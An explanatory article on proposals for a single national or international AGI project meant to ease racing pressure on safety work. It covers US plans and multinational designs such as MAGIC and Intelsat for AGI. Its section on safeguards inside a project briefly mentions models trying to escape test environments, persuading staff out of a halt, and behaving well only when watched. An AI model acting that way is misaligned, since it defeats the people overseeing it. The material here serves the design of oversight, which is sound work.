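# A single national or international AGI project as a way to remove racing pressure on safety

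## The problem of racing and the idea of a single project

A single AGI project is an organisation that does all of the most advanced AI development in a country, a bloc of countries or the whole world. No such project exists. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now do frontier development, which means training the most capable general AI systems of the day, and they compete for customers and investment. Many American politicians also see a contest between the United States and China.

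Proponents of a single project worry that powerful AI systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or give criminals and hostile states new means of attack. Preventing this takes time and money, which competing developers are reluctant to commit for fear of falling behind. Proponents argue that an organisation without competitors could take precautions without this fear.

### Why a developer may not wait

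Suppose a company has just trained a new system, and its engineers want six more months to test it and fix the problems they find. A rival is three months behind. If the company takes the six months, the rival will release an equally strong system three months before it does. Customers will move to the rival, and their money will pay for the rival's next system. The delay does little for public safety, because the rival's system comes out first and the rival chose how much to test it. So the company waits three months at most, and probably less, since it can only guess how far behind the rival is. The rival also has a reason to hurry, because each month it spends testing puts it another month behind.

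The six months are the safety cost, which is the speed, money or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. The three months are the lead, which is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, measured in months or in capability. A developer can accept a safety cost smaller than its lead and still stay ahead. Racing means speeding up or skipping safety work to finish before a rival.

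Some authors call the burden of safety work the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as computing and time that slow development. The burden need not be large for every kind of safety work. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which developers publish safety research to look responsible and build safer products because customers want them. That works only where customers can tell which products are safer. For other safety work, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race draws time and resources away from safety research.

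Estimates suggest that a leading AI company has only a short lead to use for safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts it at two to nine months, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that competitors will overtake the leader within one to twelve months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these figures, Anthropic could not take that time alone without being overtaken.

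Anthropic has said much the same in its formal policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had earlier promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it says this situation has not yet arisen. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own haste, so such statements are weak evidence of motive, but they do show that wanting to slow down is not enough. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI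 and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, admitting outside evaluators, and left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives two causes for the pressure to race. A faster laboratory improves its odds of winning the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In his model of three laboratories, one cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three jointly. The other two respond by cutting theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The industry then gets 27 percent of the reduction in risk it would get if all three made the full cut. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the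 27 percent is not a forecast, but the model shows how a careful developer can bear the full burden of its restraint and get only a fraction of the benefit.

### Removing the competitor

If the two companies in the example merged, six months of testing would still cost money and the public would still wait longer for the system, but no competitor could overtake the developer during the testing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument for a worldwide project, in which former competitors could choose the balance between development and safety research that they think appropriate. OpenAI's charter contains a small voluntary version of this idea, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start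 assisting it.

A merger of only some developers helps less, and how much it helps depends largely on who is left out. The merged project's lead is its distance from the nearest outside rival. If a foreign developer is nine months behind, merging the two domestic companies extends the lead from three months to nine, which leaves enough time for the project's six months of testing. If the foreign developer is four months behind, the merger adds only one month. Pooling chips and staff might lengthen the lead further, and bureaucracy might shorten it.

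A national project has one government in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a strong form, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. This would remove the rivalry among American companies, but not the competition with foreign developers, especially those in China.

In a coalition project, several states govern jointly while others stay outside. The project removes rivals within all its member countries. If the members include the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, the coalition can also slow the remaining rivals by refusing to supply them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. China remains a competitor unless it accepts an invitation to join.

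A global project includes all states able to build frontier AI, so it has no open rivals, though a member could still cheat in secret or leave. It is also the hardest kind of project to create. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects it to need perhaps unprecedented coordination among states, and warns that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single signatory.

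How much racing pressure remains under a national or coalition project depends on how hard outsiders are racing. A state would usually race because it believes that the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they think that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, commercial rivalry at home is the larger problem, and a national project would deal with most of it, provided that founding the project did not alarm China.

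### Arrangements with similar names

Writers on AI governance name their plans after older institutions, sometimes using the same name for very different plans. "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, is the most ambiguous of these names. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a growing coalition of companies and countries that would build secure datacentres together, share safety research and agree on a plan for scaling AI well beyond human level. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* uses it for a research institution devoted to trustworthy general-purpose AI. Forethought uses CERN's name for a project limited to safety research, which it distinguishes from a project to build AGI. It is useful to sort such plans by who would train the frontier systems.

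| Arrangement | Who trains frontier systems | What happens to the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | The project alone | Ends among those who join |
| Research pool | Separate developers | Continues, with shared safety methods |
| Inspectorate | Separate developers | Continues under common rules |
| Moratorium | Nobody | Stops while the ban holds |

A research pool is a shared laboratory or programme for safety work only. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares this kind of cooperation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. A pool can reduce the time safety work takes. If shared methods cut the testing in the example from six months to two, the company could finish it within its three-month lead. If they cut it only to four, the company would still have to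 choose between finishing the testing and staying ahead.

The usual model for an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would set or enforce standards for AI developers without building AI itself. This can solve the problem without a merger. If inspectors made both companies test for six months, the leader would keep its three-month lead. Anthropic's policy recommends outside governance of all relevant developers for this reason. But the inspectors must be able to judge how much testing is enough and catch a company that skips it. They also need authority over what drives the race. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord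 does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

Under a moratorium, nobody trains systems above the forbidden level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely, but does not propose a single project. A slowdown is milder. Under "Plan A", which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, the United States and China would verify each other's restraint while several companies in several countries continued to develop AI slowly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an argument for plans of this type. They think each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it could be sure the other was not building it, so reliable verification would be enough to stop the race.

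The categories overlap because a single project can stay single only if everyone else in its area is banned from frontier development. For example, Forethought's draft treaty for an international project forbids members from training any model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approves. Conversely, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a global project as one possible way to end a moratorium, with the moratorium's restrictions still binding on everyone outside the project.

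### What a single project needs in order to work

Four conditions have to hold before a single project makes AI development safer.

1. The merger removes the rivals that matter. If the developer setting the pace stays outside, the members give up their independence for very little time. Rivalry may also survive inside the project, where Forethought expects some racing between teams. Formal models are useful here because a modeller can change the number of racers and hold everything else fixed; in Gan's baseline, two laboratories race more slowly than three. The written plans provide evidence of a simpler sort, since their membership rules show whom they would leave out.

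2. The project spends the freed time on safety. Without a competitor it has one less reason to hurry, but its leaders may want profit, prestige or weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Forethought warns that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. The history of the bomb and of shared civilian organisations shows what merged projects have done with their freedom. The conduct of present-day AI companies shows how much of their haste comes from competition.

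3. Outsiders cannot catch up. A holdout, meaning a state or company that could do frontier development and stays outside the project, might close the gap by its own research. It might also steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, since whoever copies them has the system. Katzke and Futerman see a trap for an American superintelligence project: if rivals can spy on it they will keep pace, and if they cannot, they have a reason to attack it. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to rob but more tempting, and does not know which effect is stronger. The relevant evidence is the record of nuclear espionage, together with analysis of what excluded states could do and would want to do.

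4. Those in charge do not misuse the monopoly. Capture is the turning of the project to the private ends of a leader, an agency, a member state or a contractor. Separate developers can expose each other's malpractice and offer the public an alternative, and a merger removes both protections. Mainly for this reason Forethought's tentative judgement is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. *AI centralization and the one ring* shares the fear, while conceding that many separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. No AGI project exists to observe, so the evidence consists of analysis of voting rules, legal checks and control over the system itself, and of experience with older shared organisations.

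A design choice that helps meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Wider membership removes more rivals, but it also gives more governments a say in when to pause and more people a chance to leak the weights. Secrecy protects the weights from outsiders but also hides the leaders' conduct from the public, which is why Katzke and Futerman doubt that a hurried and secret project could remain under democratic control.

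## Plans for a project run by one government

The most detailed plans for a national project come from the United States. They show that people can design such a project in detail, including who could halt a training run and which law might force a company to cooperate. But they are poor evidence that a president or Congress would adopt the design, or that it would hold up once a rival seemed close. The plans also differ on the purpose of merging AGI efforts, and a project founded for speed may not use the time freed by less racing to work on safety.

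### Security, safety or speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known plan in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, scientists and officials first agree that AGI is close, perhaps after an AI system helps a novice make a bioweapon. The leading companies then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might be a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government under a defence contract, and he does not expect the researchers to become government employees.

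His main reason is that a private company probably cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights once that becomes China's top priority. He thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. He also objects to letting a chief executive control such a powerful weapon. He treats racing as a safety problem, since competition could push every company to rush through the period when AI systems are improving AI systems, and Western companies would have to coordinate if they wanted to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He doubts that regulation could keep up, because someone would have to decide within days, from ambiguous test results, whether to delay the next training run by three months.

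This is the central argument for a single project, but Aschenbrenner gives it only a few sentences, and much of the chapter weakens it. The same project has to beat China, and its leader has to build AGI fast. He offers no rule for how much of the lead to use up. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out its checks and balances. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he does not adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international collaboration. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a forecast rather than a recommendation. No such project exists in December 2026, but his forecast allows for a start as late as 2028.

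*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also makes a security argument, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is right, a government project would have to stop the leaks before it had any lead to use for safety work.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI first. The recommendation, as quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, does not mention safety. It defines AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a stricter definition than most and close to superintelligence. Obsolete also reports that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend racing to it, and offers no evidence that China is doing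 the same. Obsolete opposes the recommendation, but these findings are easy to check.

Axios asked two of the commissioners how they had considered the risk of humans losing control of AGI. Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about American complacency. Kuiken also said the government would work through contracts with AI companies, but left the details to the executive branch. The Commission's programme might therefore leave companies with separate contracts racing each other with public money, and if it did merge them, its stated purpose would be to go faster.

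### Four ways to take charge

A government can gain control of frontier development without owning it, and the method it uses decides how much rivalry remains.

| Route | What the government does | Rivalry among domestic companies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Owns the companies and appoints their leaders | Ends if the government merges their frontier work |
| Contract | Pays companies to build AGI on its terms | Continues unless one contract binds them all and bars outside work |
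| Licensing | Decides who may train, release or export a system | Continues among the licence holders |
| Priority access to compute | Directs chips and datacentres to a chosen developer | Fades as the others run short of hardware |

Companies would join Aschenbrenner's joint venture by agreeing to a contract. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes a compulsory route based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The act allows the executive to make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and allows the president to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to that effort. The government could use the first power to hire a developer and the second to send that developer most of the country's AI chips. Other companies would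 not be formally nationalised and would keep their owners and staff, but they would lack the hardware for a frontier training run, which would be close to a ban.

A literal reading of the act appears to allow all this, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A company that lost its chips would have a strong reason to sue, and if a court suspended the order while it heard the case, the companies could keep racing for longer than the few months of lead at stake.

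*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), includes a fictional version of this route. In its slowdown ending, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' compute to the leader, an invented company called OpenBrain, and outside experts join the oversight of its work. The extra compute helps OpenBrain retire a system it no longer trusts and train more transparent ones while staying ahead of China. The story illustrates how a merger could let the leading project slow down without losing its lead, but it is not evidence that a real merger would go this way, because the writers decided how the courts, the companies and China would react.

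### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise or likely. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposes seven safety features for a project already under way. In her view, one clear advantage over separate companies is that the project could set a single threshold for stopping and keep to it without losing to another American developer.

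Congress would create a board whose approval the project would legally need to train a large model with more compute than before, or to use a trained model for specified internal research. The board's members would be civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks in particular, since many machine learning researchers have never studied them.

Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments to the AGI board on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. The AGI board's decisions would instead bind the project, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules bind reactor operators. A simple majority could decide minor and reversible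 matters, but resuming training after a pause or using a new model internally would require a supermajority.

The board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, partly to keep the board from gaining too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two are not clearly separate, because worry about a foreign rival could make members more tolerant of risk without their noticing. Under her design, the president would also appoint the members and could choose compliant ones.

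Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocols, even a junior engineer could stop a training run at once, for example after seeing signs that the model is trying to break out of its test environment. The engineer would tell one designated colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of it. The engineer might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis.

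Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. Spies and saboteurs are a greater threat to an AGI project, and they could use false alarms to delay it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore offers a weaker version, in which staff may only request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly. The choice between the two versions depends on how fast a loss of control could happen, and she notes that experts disagree about that.

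The project would also pause for scheduled board votes before and after the main training run, before any internal use of the model, and before the model received new access to computers or data. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The project would continue only if the case was convincing and a supermajority of the board voted to proceed.

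A dissent channel would handle concerns that are too slow-moving or uncertain to justify an emergency halt, such as an engineer's belief that the project's tests cannot detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. Several US agencies let employees register such disagreements, but leaders often have to do little more than read them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a procedure that ends in a decision, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections. The panel should have relevant expertise and sit outside the objector's chain of command. The objector could stay anonymous by having a stand-in argue the case, and could appeal the decision.

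Whistleblowers have weak legal protection. The law protects government contractors from retaliation if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer may be unable to prove that a danger from AI is specific before it happens. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Protection matters more in a single project than in a company, because a dissenter who leaves has no domestic competitor to join.

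The remaining features supply information and prepare for bad news:

- Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. An emergency channel could follow the government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, which cut delivery to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year.
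- An internal audit team would look for failures in the safety work. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, without having to manage the project or defend its schedule.
- An intelligence office would track foreign progress and plan for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup by project staff. It would be independent of the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify haste.
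- A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, such as chips that refuse forbidden computations, so that the government could change course from racing to restraint.
- A plan for automated research would limit how far AI systems could speed up the project. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Following her rules would therefore delay AGI until the science improved, and she thinks the project should accept the delay. This conflicts with the Commission's plan, because Congress would have to fund a programme to win a race while giving a board the power, and quite possibly the duty, to stop it. Her design shows that lawmakers could write such a constraint, and most of its parts have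 working precedents, but none of those precedents had to hold when people believed a hostile state was months from a decisive weapon.

### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the idea of a national programme but reject the Manhattan Project as its model in favour of the Apollo programme. Chessen was then a fellow at the RAND Corporation, and Martell is a former chief AI officer of the Defense Department. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret and military and had a single purpose, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

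They think that fear of nuclear weapons held back nuclear power in the United States despite its good safety record, and that a secret AGI project would similarly damage public trust in AI. They also doubt that AGI would be a wonder weapon, decisive simply by existing. They expect something more like a general-purpose technology, which would give the advantage to the country that applies it most widely. On that view, secrecy does more harm than good, and a contest in building datacentres and power stations would suit China, which is good at large construction projects.

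Chessen and Martell give their programme seven aims: spreading AI through the economy, funding useful civilian applications, supporting research that companies neglect, paying for safety and security research, building a national store of data, expanding energy production, and using diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating. Two of these aims relate directly to racing. Public money for safety research could make precautions cheaper for every developer, and a peaceful programme might alarm China less than a military one.

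But none of the seven aims requires American companies to stop competing at the frontier, so for safety the programme would amount to a research pool. The programme is also meant to strengthen American dominance in AI, which gives the government a reason to keep the companies advancing. If AGI does turn out to be an ordinary general-purpose technology, the case for a merger is weaker, because losing by a few months would not be a disaster. Openness is harder to justify if a small lead would confer overwhelming power, since it gives the lead away.

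### What Washington has done

The Trump administration took up the comparison with Apollo in November 2025, when it announced the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, opens by declaring that America is in a race for global technology dominance in AI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the resources it uses for the mission into one secure platform. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* reports that these include its national laboratories' supercomputers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the mission, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries it out. Its priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

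The Genesis Mission centralises government computers and data for science, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still train their frontier systems separately. Nvidia, the chip designer, has committed computing resources and expertise to the mission, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), but it has not merged into it.

The Genesis Mission's work is also widely spread, with 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). One round of awards in October totaled $159 million, Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*. That round is only part of the budget, but it is about a six-hundredth of what Chessen and Martell think Apollo would cost per year today. Even so, Darío Gil, the official in charge, has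 had to dispute reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

The government came closer to controlling a frontier developer in June 2026, through export law. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to delay the release of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An official told Axios that the company went ahead anyway (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying.

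The government and Anthropic described the danger differently. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

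After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day. OpenAI had delayed a full launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

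The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

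The dispute is better evidence of government power than any written plan. Officials took a leading system off the market within hours, without a new law. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. This process was very different from having a board of experts vote on a published safety case.

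The order is weak evidence that such power can slow a race. It restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next ones, and it gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try a competitor. To reduce racing, a licence would have to cover training as well as release, and apply to all the leading companies at once.

### The argument over nationalisation

Government takeover of AI companies is now an ordinary political issue. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the government own half of each large AI company. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, also cites reports that Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about federal shareholdings or a share of profits. Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls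 hard nationalisation, and softer forms that work through shares and partnerships. He argues that people discover which ideas and products work through competition, and that a government owner would end up choosing which companies and technical methods to support. He would address the harms of AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to confiscate the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and its ownership as a matter of popular sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This goes much further than the forced contracts and control over supplies that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, and experts dispute whether the act allows even those.

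Thierer and Ackerman are mainly concerned with other questions, but their arguments bear on racing. Thierer warns that nationalisation would end competition, which is what supporters of a single project hope for, at least at the frontier. He and they disagree about whether the discoveries that come from rivalry between laboratories outweigh the harm done by haste. Ackerman's arguments support a change of owner, which would not by itself slow development. A government that owned OpenAI and Anthropic could still run them as competing divisions, or combine them and order them to hurry. Sanders's half-share would give the government an interest in both companies, and so less reason to want either one to beat the other. It would relieve the pressure on safety only if officials used their votes to make both companies slow down, and accepted that this might reduce revenue and the lead over China.

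## Plans for a project run by several governments

A project run by several governments can include some of the foreign rivals that a national project leaves out, but its members have to agree on who makes decisions and who gets the benefits.

Four plans are detailed enough to compare on these points. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one laboratory for the whole world. Forethought proposes a US-led coalition called Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a US-led coalition that would start small and grow. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels proposes a European laboratory. Brundage and CFG both call their projects CERN for AI, but the two would affect racing in very different ways. In the table,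 FLOP means the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Plan | Members | Votes | Who builds | Banned outside | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | No rule proposed | One secure international laboratory | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Member states |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy in | By equity, with 52% for the US | Companies under contract | Unapproved training above 10^27 FLOP | Shareholders, and non-members that keep the rules |
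| American-led CERN for AI | The US and allies first, all countries eventually | Not settled | Existing companies, pooling more over time | Nothing at first | Everyone, mostly through weaker copies of the systems |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Partly by investment | In-house teams and outside researchers | Nothing | Members and partner companies |

### A world monopoly

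MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that its members forbid every other training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing. Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would block larger runs. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

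The monopoly is necessary for the laboratory's technical programme. Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to move away from today's very large models, whose inner workings nobody understands, and towards designs that people can interpret and whose limits they know in advance. It would first try to build a system that it could prove safe and that roughly matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It would then move slowly to more capable systems. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

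Hausenloy and colleagues concede that such designs give up some performance for safety and would lose to opaque models that use more computing power. A single project could still pursue them, but competing developers could not. *Taking control* (2023) similarly argues that with a worldwide cap on computing, MAGIC could study how to control powerful AI without getting "locked into a dangerous race".

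The institution would have to be very closed. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and promise not to take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this could slow safety research, which benefits from many groups trying different approaches, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. The research could also be dangerous. If a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model leaked, it might make the largest models much stronger. As algorithms improved, members would have to keep lowering the limit on training outside the project.

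Every country could join MAGIC's ban and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would see the most sensitive work. The first benefits would probably be medical and scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share. These benefits give a country without an AI industry good reasons to sign. The United States, however, could lose its lead, and MAGIC mainly offers it greater safety.

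Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would require. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing national moratoria, then turning them into a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of such a treaty. But without a voting rule, it is impossible to tell who in MAGIC would decide that a system was safe enough, or what would happen if the United States and China disagreed.

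### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives much more weight to what the US government might accept. Its central idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day.

The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories. Companies and all other countries, including China, could also invest.

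The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford, and own the resulting models. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. A member with permission to train its own model above the 10^27 limit would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not do much AI research by itself. Because the limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, much more commercial development would stay legal.

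Non-members would also benefit if they stayed in good standing, meaning that they had not trained models above the limit without permission or attacked a member, for instance by hacking. They would receive part of the profits, access to models that the project chose to open, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy frontier chips, and countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought hopes that these terms would make outsiders less inclined to race or to steal the project's model weights.

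Two safeguards would work even if the United States won every vote. Half of the datacentres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut the datacentres down. Forethought doubts that the US government would agree to this. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

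The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and split the key among the founders. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that hides a key in a random curve and gives each holder one point on it. To let any six of the nine recover the key, the founders would choose a type of curve that six points determine exactly. Five holders together would learn nothing about the key. This protects stored weights better than a model in use, because on ordinary hardware somebody has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the hardware would be in the United States.

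According to Forethought, the United States might share a project to split the costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could refuse to sell the machines that print advanced chips, and a group of countries could start a rival project, as European states did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought admits that such threats are far outside current politics, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed that AGI was close.

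### How the votes add up

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the last 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes, and all others a simple majority.

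Suppose that countries buy the whole 23 percent. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, can pass any ordinary decision alone. For a major decision it needs another 14.7 points. The other founders hold 15, which is just enough if they all agree, but if even one medium-sized founder objects, the United States has to find votes elsewhere. All the other countries together have only 48 percent, so they cannot pass anything against the United States, but they can block a major decision with more than a third of the votes. The other founders and the countries in good standing have 25 percent between them, so they would need more than 8 points from the countries that bought in.

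Major decisions include:

- which company to hire;
- limits on the values that developers build into the AI, such as a ban on loyalty to one country;
- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- which countries to exclude or treat as being in good standing;
- how to enforce the rules and amend the treaty.

Members would also need two thirds of the votes to adopt a safety policy for developing stronger systems. Other matters are ordinary, and these would seem to include pauses that the safety policy does not require, so the United States could slow the project down on its own. It could also refuse a pause that every other member wanted, and the others' only remedy would be the kill switches.

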